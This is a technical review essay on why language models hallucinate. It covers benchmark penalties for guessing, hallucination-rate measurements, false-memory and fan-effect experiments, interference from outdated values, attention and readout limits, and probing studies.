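Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)-(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p-t$. Answering therefore raises the expected score when $p$ is greater than $t$ and lowers it when $p$ is smaller. The penalty is 1 point for $t=0.5$, 3 points for $t=0.75$ and 9 points for $t=0.9$. The paper gives 2 points for $t=0.75$, but this appears to be a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to $t=2/3$. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example falls from 76 to 52 and the cautious model stays at 70. With a penalty of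 9, the guesser scores −140.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the confidence threshold should be stated, because otherwise a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty and graders will disagree about what the penalty should be. They also want the stated threshold included in the tests that developers already compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

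The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but how much these tests shape the models is less certain. The survey covers public tests, and developers may use different rewards in post-training. A developer that cares about its users has reasons to penalise falsehoods however leaderboards score them. Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed only the grading and kept the rest of the training the same, so they have shown that the incentive exists but not how large its effect is.

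### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar argument about incentives when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once in its own words and without tools. The topics include law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. This rate is much higher than the share of all responses that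 are wrong, which is 10% in this example.

Strong models differ enormously on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. (The figures for the Claude and GPT models are at their maximum effort setting.)

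The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t=0.5$. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how four of the models would rank under other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
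| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

A penalty of 9 exactly reverses the ranking produced with no penalty. The last column is unfair to the Claude models, which might have declined more questions if the test had carried such a penalty. But the reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on the grading rule, and why a developer that looks only at accuracy has little reason to prefer a model like Argon.

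The rate can fall without lowering accuracy. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If the newer model had only learned to decline more questions, its accuracy would have fallen because it would have made fewer lucky guesses.

Public tests can't be the whole explanation for guessing, since companies that compete on the same leaderboards produce models with rates as far apart as 4% and 59%. Developers evidently have considerable control over the rate. Some grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate.

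Even that small weight discourages weak guesses on this test. A model that gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and declines the rest earns 11 points towards the index. If it guesses on 120 of the questions it had declined and gets half right, its total falls to 10.94. For a model that starts with 1,800 correct answers, guessing raises the total only when the chance of being right is above about 56%. The firm lists no similar credit for abstaining in the index's other eight tests.

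Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but the test doesn't separate guesses from sincere mistakes. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer should give it under any of the penalties above, and it would still count towards the rate. So a high rate could come from a willingness to guess or from poor monitoring, and probably comes from both.

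### What incentives leave unexplained

Incentives can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it gives one particular false answer. Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that the right answer to each question is drawn at random, with every option equally likely. It therefore predicts how often a model will be wrong about birthdays, but not which wrong date it will give. DeepSeek's three different dates look like guesses. But Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts when the right word was "unilateralism", and a reward for guessing would not favor that word over any other wrong one. The similarity view at least explains why the error was a related term.

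*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise notes that wrong answers are not always random guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. Some detection methods check for disagreement among repeated answers to the same question, which could catch DeepSeek's wrong birthdays but not an error that the model repeats every time.

Kalai and colleagues accept that errors also have other causes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute these errors to the model's limitations, partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better grading might have led V3 to decline the question, but it wouldn't have enabled the model to produce the correct count.

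Limited storage causes errors even under fair grading. In the earlier example of Guo and Li's theorem, a memory with 2 bits per fact gave every fact and a quarter of the non-facts the same score, 0.8. Suppose a test has equal numbers of facts and non-facts and uses the penalty of 3 points for $t=0.75$. Accepting a statement that scores 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the best policy is to accept all such statements, although a fifth of them are false. With the penalty of 9 points, accepting one loses a point on average, so the best policy is to abstain on all of them, and the model confirms none of the facts it has stored.

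Stating the penalty in the question could help separate these explanations. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds. If a model guesses only because guessing raises its score, it should withhold the answers it is least confident in as the threshold rises. The errors it still makes at $t=0.9$ are answers it is wrongly confident in, and changing the grading alone is unlikely to remove them.

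## Do models report words that were never in the context?

Rewards for guessing matter less when the question is whether a word was on a list, because a model can answer "no" as easily as "yes". The word lists that produce false memories in people are therefore a good way to look for the other causes of false recall.

In *Memory GAPS* (2024), models received 48 words to remember and then a series of cue words. For each cue, they had to say whether it was on the list or which listed word it brought to mind. In a "delayed" version, the list came at the start of a chat and the cues followed one by one. Unlike a person, who would have to remember the list, the model could still read it because the whole chat stayed in its context. The same is true of nearly all the tests below, so they measure how well a model uses text that is still in its context.

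### Lists that stay in view

Barman and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B each of the 24 lists from the human experiments and asked whether the lure, a word missing from the list, was on it. They ran every list five times, and the model never answered yes. A test using embeddings of the same lists had accepted 58% of the lures. The model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes for a text at each layer, did not separate the lures from the listed words either.

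Barman and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, saying that the model checks the list and so isn't misled by the resemblance. But they scored the first "yes" or "no" in each reply, so the model didn't need to write out any check. A simpler explanation is that attention can match the exact word, using details that an overall comparison of hidden states misses. The score of zero is also less certain than it looks, because a model that accepts 12% of lures would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 24. The repeated runs add little if the model tends to repeat its answers.

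Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a longer list of 120 words made by combining eight of the lists. They then tested it on 48 words, half of them new. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, even when it had to solve arithmetic problems before the test. It also mistook 11% of the lures and 5% of the other new words for studied ones.

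Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory effect. The effect is in the same direction as in people, but Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 72% to 81% of lures. The test had only eight lures from studied lists, so an acceptance rate of 11% is less than one lure per run. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure, but each was tested only once, too few runs to show that they do better than GPT-4.1.

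The broadest test, in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. It covered 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The models accepted 45% of lures on average, compared with 77% for people in the study that supplied the human data. A warning about the lures reduced the rate by about 5 percentage points for both models and people.

The published differences imply that the models also accepted about 29% of unrelated new words, so much of the 45% average reflects a general tendency to say yes. Only 21 of the 54 models said yes reliably more often to studied words than to new ones. The other 33 were hardly doing the task, even though the studied words were in their context.

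The 21 models that passed accepted lures about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated words (uncertainty range about 28 to 57), close to the 46-point gap in people. The effect of resemblance persisted in larger models. The gap was about 35 points in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, compared with 16 for the whole panel. Larger models are probably better at rejecting unrelated words, which makes their remaining confusion about lures easier to see.

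It isn't clear why these results differ so much from those for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. The studies used different models, prompts and test procedures, and Hou and colleagues didn't test people on their text versions. But models evidently don't always use an exact record in their context.

A second test in the same study shows more clearly that models can copy most of a list and still make many errors when asked about it. In the California Verbal Learning Test, which uses a list of 16 words, the models recalled 13.5 words on their first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. But on the recognition test, the models accepted 28% of new words as having been on the list, compared with 4% for people. When given cues, the models produced an average of 19 words that weren't on the list, while people produced about one.

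Even fairly small models copy well. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) had six open models repeat strings of 50 digits, and all of them were at least 99% accurate. People typically manage about seven digits. The same models scored between 0% and 83% when asked to reverse just 15 digits, and the larger model in each of the three families did better. The digits were equally available in both tasks, so the difficulty lay in manipulating them.

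Familiarity with the experiment could also affect the word-list results. The SLEEP list has been in psychology papers since the 1990s, and a model trained on those papers may have learned that "sleep" is the lure. Hou and colleagues note that published materials may be in the training data and that they didn't check for this. New lists with the same structure would be a better test, particularly for models that reject every lure.

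### Keeping only one of two memories

The most informative experiment removes the exact record and leaves a compressed one. As in their dictionary test, Afendulev and colleagues did this by resetting one of the two stores in their hybrid models. After a model had read a list, they asked, for example, whether the list contained the exact word "sleep".

The lists had eight to ten words. For each of three random seeds, the researchers tested 100 lists with a missing associate, 100 with an unrelated word that was absent, and 100 with a word that was present. The unrelated words matter because a damaged model might answer yes to everything. The researchers also checked that the recurrent state affected the output, because some software ignores a restored state without warning when it processes a question in one piece. Without that check, a model that had received no list could have been mistaken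 for one with a poor memory.

With both stores, the models rejected every lure and every unrelated word, and accepted 97% to 100% of listed words. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when only one store was available. The last two models had only one seed.

| Model | Recurrent state: lures | Recurrent state: unrelated | Recurrent state: listed | Attention: lures | Attention: unrelated | Attention: listed |
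|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 | 10 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45 | 0 | 72 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 18 | 99 | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 1 | 48 | 29 | 20 | 100 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 11 | 86 |

Qwen3.5-9B shows the pattern most clearly. When it has only the recurrent state, its d′ is about 3.8 for telling listed words from unrelated ones but only about 0.25 for telling them from lures. Roediger and McDermott's students showed the same pattern, with values of 1.6 and −0.2. The state seems to retain the list's topic but very little about which words were on it.

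With attention alone, three of the four main models rejected nearly all the lures. The fourth, Falcon-H1-7B, accepted 60% of lures but also 56% of unrelated words, which suggests that it mostly tended to answer yes and that resemblance had little extra effect. With only the recurrent state, its acceptance rate was 81 percentage points higher for lures than for unrelated words, but Afendulev and colleagues advise caution about this model because it answers yes so readily.

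In both of the larger models, attention alone accepted about 30% of lures, and in Qwen3.5-27B the rate was the same with either store alone. Attention alone also missed some listed words in most of the models, which the intact models rarely did. The intact models' perfect scores therefore depended on both stores working together.

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors, like those in the dictionary test, may come from the reset itself. The low rates for unrelated words are evidence against the reset causing a general bias towards "yes", since the model would then accept those words too. But damage from the reset could also make a model rely on a vague sense of the topic that it would normally ignore.

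The researchers combined intact stores from two different texts to test dictionary values and response languages, but they report no such test for lures. One could pair the attention store from a list about metals with the recurrent state from the SLEEP list, then ask the model whether "sleep" appeared. An answer of "no" would mean that attention was overriding a false familiarity signal from the recurrent state. An answer of "yes" would mean that the recurrent state can cause false recognition even when the attention store holds an intact, exact record of another list.

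A related test shows that a model can look up an instruction without following it. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B to answer only in a certain language and then asked which language that was. With attention alone, 90% of its replies contained the language's English name, as in "French", and only 5% gave the name in the language itself, as in "Français". With the recurrent state alone, the figures were 10% and 95%. The test covered only 20 languages, but the larger language test from the same study supports the same conclusion.

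The word-list experiment and its controls are good evidence that a lossy memory can produce false recognition much like a person's. They also suggest that exact lookup largely prevents the error on short lists when the whole model is working. This matters for any system that discards the original text, including an agent that keeps only a summary of earlier conversations. However, the size of the recurrent state may not be the reason for the false recognition, because the state failed the dictionary test even with very short dictionaries.

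### "Sunlight" from "sunflower" and "moonlight"

A memory can also preserve the parts of what it stored but not which parts belonged together. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes memory conjunction errors. To test for these, Afendulev and colleagues gave the hybrids lists that included words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" and then asked about "sunlight". For comparison, other lists contained only one part of the tested word, neither part, or the word itself.

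With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of the recombined words. It accepted 18% when only the first part was on the list, 5% when only the second part was, and 10% when neither was. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 17% of the recombined words and Falcon-H1-3B accepted 15%, and neither model accepted more than 8% in any comparison. Having both parts on the list therefore raised the error rate by more than the separate effects of the parts would suggest. The intact models accepted at most 2% of recombined words.

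This effect is much smaller than the one for lures like "sleep", and it may have a different cause. Qwen3.5-9B accepted only 27% of the compound words that really were on the list, so its recurrent state had lost most of them. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words but also 68% of words with neither part on the list. Recombination had no effect in Qwen3.5-27B, where words with one familiar part produced as many errors as words with two. The results support the idea that the recurrent state loses the connections between parts, but only weakly and only in some models.

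### Rearranged facts

Recombination causes more trouble when the parts are people, objects and places. Suppose a text states that the doctor is in the park and the artist is in the library. A reader who remembers all four words but not how they were paired might agree that the doctor is in the library. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on this kind of question with the full context available to the model.

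In the first version, the model read 32 facts. When each person and each place appeared in only one fact, it answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. When each appeared in two facts, accuracy fell to 91.5%. Psychologists call this the fan effect, and an item's fan is the number of facts that share it.

The second, much longer version gave the model 980 facts about objects and locations with invented names, in which an item's fan ranged from 1 to 20. The researchers then asked about all 980 facts and 980 rearranged ones, mixing the different fans together. They ran the test five times, with new names each time, for a total of 9,800 questions.

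The model almost never missed a real fact, with a hit rate of 97.0% for items with a fan of 1 and 98.8% for items with a fan of 20. But its false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, so it accepted more than half the rearranged facts whose parts appeared most often. These rates correspond to a drop in signal-detection sensitivity (d′) from about 2.8 to 2.2 and a shift in bias from −0.5 to −1.2. The model became somewhat worse at telling real facts from rearranged ones and much more biased toward accepting both.

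The similarity view predicts this, and MINERVA 2 shows why. Suppose that a rearranged fact has a similarity of 0.5 to every stored fact that shares its object or its location, and 0 to all others. With a fan of $n$, there are $2n$ such facts. A real fact matches its own trace perfectly and shares a part with $2(n-1)$ others, so the totals are

$$I_{\text{rearranged}}=2n\times0.5^3=0.25n,\qquad I_{\text{real}}=1+2(n-1)\times0.5^3=0.75+0.25n$$

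With a fan of 1, the total is 0.25 for a rearranged fact and 1 for a real one, so any threshold between them gives perfect answers. With a fan of 20, the totals are 5 and 5.75. A threshold that worked for the first pair would accept both, because each shared part adds a little familiarity to both real and rearranged facts.

GPT-4.1's probabilities moved in a similar way. Cao and colleagues found that its average log odds of answering "yes" over "no" rose as the fan grew, from about −4.7 to 0 for rearranged facts and from about 6.6 to 8.3 for real facts. A competing theory holds that an item's facts share a limited amount of activation, so each one should become harder to recognise as the fan grows, but the real facts didn't. However, the researchers haven't yet fitted the two theories to the individual answers, and similar behaviour doesn't show that GPT-4.1 adds up similarities as MINERVA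 2 does.

People also make more of these errors as the fan increases. In one human study that Cao and colleagues cite, false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4. In another, they rose from 3% at a fan of 1 to 7% at a fan of 2, but people also recognised fewer of the real facts.

Length seems to matter as much as shared parts. GPT-4.1 accepted 12.7% of rearranged facts over the first 280 questions of the long test and 64.9% over the last 280, while its hit rate rose from 95.5% to 99.0%. Its answer to a rearranged fact hardly depended on whether its previous answer was yes or no, so it wasn't just repeating "yes". But all the questions stayed in the context, and each mentioned the same objects and locations again, often in false combinations, so the test can't separate the effect of a longer text from the effect of more misleading mentions.

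Comparing the two versions also suggests that tests with short lists underestimate the problem. Even for items with a fan of 1, accuracy fell from 99.1% in the short version to 89.3% in the long one. The invented names probably explain little of this drop, because replacing the people and places in the short version with random strings lowered accuracy only to 96.8%. A model that rejects "sleep" after reading fifteen words may still accept a false pairing after reading a contract or patient file with hundreds of similar entries.

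None of these studies tested a closed model newer than GPT-4.1, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. The long lists of rearranged facts would reveal more about current closed models than the SLEEP list, which GPT-4.1 and several smaller models already handle well.

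## Is the difference between near-duplicates lost inside the model or left unused?

GPT-4.1 accepted more than half of the rearranged facts whose parts appeared most often, although the true facts were in its context. The model may have lost the information that distinguishes true pairings from false ones, so that no later step could recover it, or it may have kept that information without using it in the answer. Training or a better prompt can help a model use information it still has, but preventing the loss requires changing how the model stores or processes information.

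### How rivals share attention

The attention formula gives every token in the context some weight, so near-duplicates take weight away from the item the model needs. Suppose the right item's match score is higher than those of $k$ rivals by $D$, and all other scores are too low to matter. The right item's share of the attention is then

$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-D}}$$

With $D=3$, the right item's share is 0.50 against 20 rivals and 0.17 against 100. To keep a share of 0.99, it needs a lead of 7.6 over 20 rivals and 9.2 over 100. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) proves that the formula gives the smallest possible share when every rival trails by at least $D$. If a single detail separates the right item from its rivals, the lead depends entirely on how strongly the attention head responds to that detail.

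The model can still answer correctly when the right item gets a small share of the weight. With 100 rivals and a lead of 3, the right item gets about 20 times as much weight as any single rival. If the rivals all contain different values, the right value is still the strongest one in the mix. But if they all contain the same wrong value, such as an outdated dose, that value gets 83% of the weight and outweighs the right one.

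Real rivals don't all have the same score, and the highest one matters most. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the scores as random draws from a bell curve. The highest of $N$ draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, which is 3.0 for 100 rivals and 4.3 for 10,000. The lead that the right item needs over the average rival therefore grows slowly as rivals are added. The scores they measured in two open models didn't follow a bell curve, but the highest scores in Llama-3-8B were still within 7% of the prediction for 20, 50 and 100 rivals.

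*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) shows that adding a copy of a rival always increases the rivals' total weight. But if the number of rivals stays fixed, making their scores more alike tends to reduce that total, because there are fewer independent chances of a very high score. So rivals do extra harm through this route when they resemble the right item, not when they resemble each other.

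### Old values in place of new ones

Ordinary conversations produce competing near-duplicates whenever a value changes. A patient's blood pressure or a project deadline may change several times, and every earlier value stays in the context.

Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *Unable to Forget*. They gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", with between 3 and 400 successive values for each of 46 categories. The model had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. It fell more slowly for larger models, but nearly all the mid-sized ones reached zero at 400 updates. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the text length constant, and telling the models that earlier values were out of date helped very little.

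Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the latest value. When each category had 300 values, the 39 models they compared got the first value right 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new learning disrupts older memories more than older memories disrupt new learning.

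They also sorted about 15,000 errors, from 54 models, by type:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Under 1% of the errors were invented values. When a model gave a wrong value, it was almost always an intrusion from the same category (93% of the time for the first value and 97% for the latest). But in roughly half the errors the model gave no value at all, so intrusions made up only about half of all errors.

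Some of the failures may not be memory failures. Chattaraj and Raj combine each model's accuracy at six different numbers of updates into one score. For the latest value, OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini both score exactly 22.0, the score a model would get if it were always right with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more. Yet o1 found the first value every time, even among 300. Interference seems unlikely to make the same model miss the last of 10 values, so missing or unreadable replies may explain some of these failures.

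*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using long texts of the same length with and without updates to a value. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the value never changed. When the value was updated repeatedly, the model made 333 errors, all of them values from the text rather than invented ones. It gave an old value of the right variable in 331 cases and copied a different value in the other two.

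Newer models can handle many more updates. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave an old one for 32 of 36 prompts, even after some brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues made the task harder with logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18, although nine of the Opus runs reached the output limit before finishing. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received the final state directly. But these logs require a model to follow a long chain of moves, so a calculation mistake could produce the same errors as confusing old and new values.

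### Rivals with identical wording

Ghaffari and colleagues also varied how closely the wrong items resembled the right one. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, for the code. It was right every time when the other sentences were unrelated or contained numbers in the same format under a different label, such as "backup code". When the other sentences had the same wording and differed only in the number, accuracy fell to 0% with 20 of them, 7% with 50 and 0% with 100.

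The researchers then kept the number of distractors at 50 and varied the number $k$ that had identical wording, with 15 trials per setting. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a random pick among the $k+1$ sentences with that wording.

| Identical rivals ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
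| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

A single trial changes the accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, so the model's results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Any reader would also have to guess, because if a text contains two sentences that each give "the secret code", nothing in it shows which one the question is about. The collapse is therefore not evidence that the model lost a difference it could have used. But the perfect score with "backup code" shows that even a small model can keep 100 similar sentences apart when a label distinguishes them.

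Larger models made a few errors on questions that did have an answer. Ghaffari and colleagues gave them 300 records about fictional characters and asked, for example, for the name of one character's castle. When every record used the same template with a different character, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% to 89% and GPT-4.1's from 100% to 97%. The Claude figure is based on only 36 answers, because about a third of its calls failed. GPT-4.1 made three errors across this test and another in which the characters shared a surname. Each time it cited the right record but gave the wrong answer, so it apparently found the record and misreported its contents.

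### Two theorems about the final state

A transformer produces each token from its final state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes for the most recent token. If two texts lead to the same final state, the model must respond to them the same way. One theorem shows that different texts can lead to almost the same final state, and another shows that they practically never lead to exactly the same one.

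In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence of tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that if the effect of a token's position fades with distance, the two final states get closer together as the sequences grow. They call this representational collapse.

It happens because attention takes averages, and one token has little effect on the average of many. The plain average of 300 digits that are all 1 except for a single 0 is 0.9967. For 600 digits it is 0.9983. Many language models compute with a 16-bit number format called bf16, in which the largest number below 1 is 0.9961. The first average rounds to 0.9961, which still differs from 1, but the second rounds to exactly 1, the same result as if every digit were 1.

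Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B. Once a row of ones reached about 50 digits, adding another 1 made almost no difference to the final state at the model's precision. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct, which suggests that long runs of the same token are the main problem.

They also asked Gemini 1.5, a large model from 2024, for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in 0. At around 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 improved the results considerably. The zero must still have been available somewhere in the model's context memory, because otherwise the hint could not have helped.

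*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models are injective, meaning that different prompts always lead to different final states. The proof uses the distance between two prompts' final states, which depends on the model's parameters. Because a transformer is built from real-analytic functions, a particular kind of smooth function, this distance is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on an infinitely thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One can construct parameters that give the two prompts different final states, so the distance isn't zero for all values. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing exactly on the thin set, and the paper shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't push them onto it. The number of prompts up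 to a given length is finite, so the result holds for all of them at once.

They then looked for exceptions by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, and found no two prompts with the same final state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62, far above their cutoff of 0.000001 for counting two states as equal. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, which produced 343 billion more pairs per model and no matches. Even models with weights compressed to four or eight bits had no matches.

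The two theorems are compatible because a distance can shrink without reaching zero. In the example with ones and a zero, the average differs from 1 by $1/n$, which is positive for every length $n$. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that some difference exists when the arithmetic is exact, and they name rounding to lower precision as a possible exception. Their searches used ordinary text and computer code, so they would rarely have included pairs like those Barbero and colleagues constructed.

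Because of rounding, some different prompts must produce identical final states once prompts are long enough. Suppose the final state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are therefore more possible 4,000-token prompts than final states, and some prompts must share one. But most of these prompts would be gibberish, and this argument doesn't show that any two texts a person might write would share a final state.

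A one-to-one state also isn't necessarily usable. An encrypted file is one-to-one with its original, but nobody can read it without the key. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from GPT-2's states at each position. They recovered 67% of the prompts exactly, and 97.5% after they doubled the number of search steps and considered more candidate tokens. Most failures involved common words such as prepositions, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The states contained the information, but the less thorough search confused tokens with similar embeddings.

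Neither theorem shows what happened to the rearranged facts. A detail missing from one final state may still be available in the keys and values of earlier tokens. The more useful question is whether the right detail is present in the model's internal activity when it gives a wrong answer.

### A test with letters

Gong tested this directly with the N-back task, which psychologists use to study short-term memory. People see a series of letters and decide for each one whether it matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "r, k, t, r" is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is k. The r three places back is a lure. A match and a lure contain the same letter and may differ by only one position, so they are very simple near-duplicates.

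Gong gave the task to 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples and then a series of 24 letters. The typical model's sensitivity d′ fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back. In the 2-back version, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures one place away from the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. (Both figures are medians.)

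Gong looked for the missing information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a model's internal activity, in this case whether a letter was a match or a lure. Given a random match and a random lure from the 2-back test, the models favored the answer "match" more strongly for the actual match 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probe ranked the two correctly almost 100% of the time. In the 3-back test, the figures were 58% for the models and 98% for the probe. Even when a model had wrongly reported a match, the probe identified the letter as a lure 95% of the time in 2-back and 86% in 3-back.

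So the models had computed where the matching letter was, but their answers barely reflected it. The computation must have happened inside the models, because the probe couldn't distinguish matches from lures before the first layer, where only the current letter is available. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. However, a probe has an advantage over the model because it trains on labelled examples of this distinction. Its success shows that the information is present and easy to read, but the model may still lack a working mechanism for reading it.

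### Where attention went

Gong also recorded where the most important attention heads attended. When a model missed a real match, these heads usually gave the right position at least as much attention as its neighbours. They attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of misses, depending on $N$. In 41% to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the right letter, but their output pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

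In 91% to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target position. Gong considers this normal, because the heads search for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure's position. On this account, the mistake comes afterwards, when the model treats the letter as a match without using the information about the letter's position.

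To find the cause, Gong altered the models' internal activity during the task. Making the most important attention heads focus more sharply on their best match typically raised d′ by only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each position, except at the target position, raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. In Qwen2.5-14B, this raised d′ for 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided 2-back score of 2.42. Removing an equally large random part of the internal activity made almost no difference.

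Gong concludes that the models find the right item but fail at readout because the content of other items interferes. The evidence supports this well for missed matches but less well for lures. Sharper attention would only make a head focus more strongly on a lure it had already picked, so the small gain from sharpening rules out blurred attention but not attention to the wrong place. Removing the other items' letters also affects attention as well as readout, because a model computes its attention keys from the same internal activity. A lure whose letter is half erased therefore attracts less attention. The procedure also requires knowing which position is the right one, which is what the model fails to work out.

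Guo and colleagues studied repeated updates and also found that the right information was present, but they reached a different diagnosis. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave an old value, a probe that chose among 21 values assigned the current one an average probability of 85% and 82%, respectively. With randomly shuffled labels, it assigned 3% to 6%. This probe read the final state, so the current value had survived to the last step before the answer.

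But Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, because old values received a larger share of it when Qwen answered wrongly. When they shifted attention towards the current value by an amount adjusted to each prompt, they corrected 84% to 95% of old-value errors in five models and left nearly all the right answers unchanged. A fixed shift corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. As in Gong's experiment, the model had outside help, since a separate program had already identified the current value. Writing that value into the prompt worked better than shifting attention in the Qwen and Mistral models, but not in the Llama and Gemma models.

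One of their experiments avoids this problem. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, they identified attention heads that promoted old values and removed them. On new examples, this corrected 38% of the old-value errors, compared with 9% when they removed random heads from the same layers. Removing heads gave the model no new information about which value was current, so it must already have had enough to answer those questions correctly.

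The two diagnoses describe similar failures. In both tasks, the model attends to items with the right content, either the same letter or the same variable, but doesn't use their order to choose among them. Whether this is a failure of attention or of readout depends on which step should have used the order, but in both cases the information was available and went unused. The transformer architecture doesn't prevent models from using it. Gong trained small two-layer transformers on the N-back task alone, and those with suitable position encodings did equally well at every $N$, with a d′ of at least 4.5.

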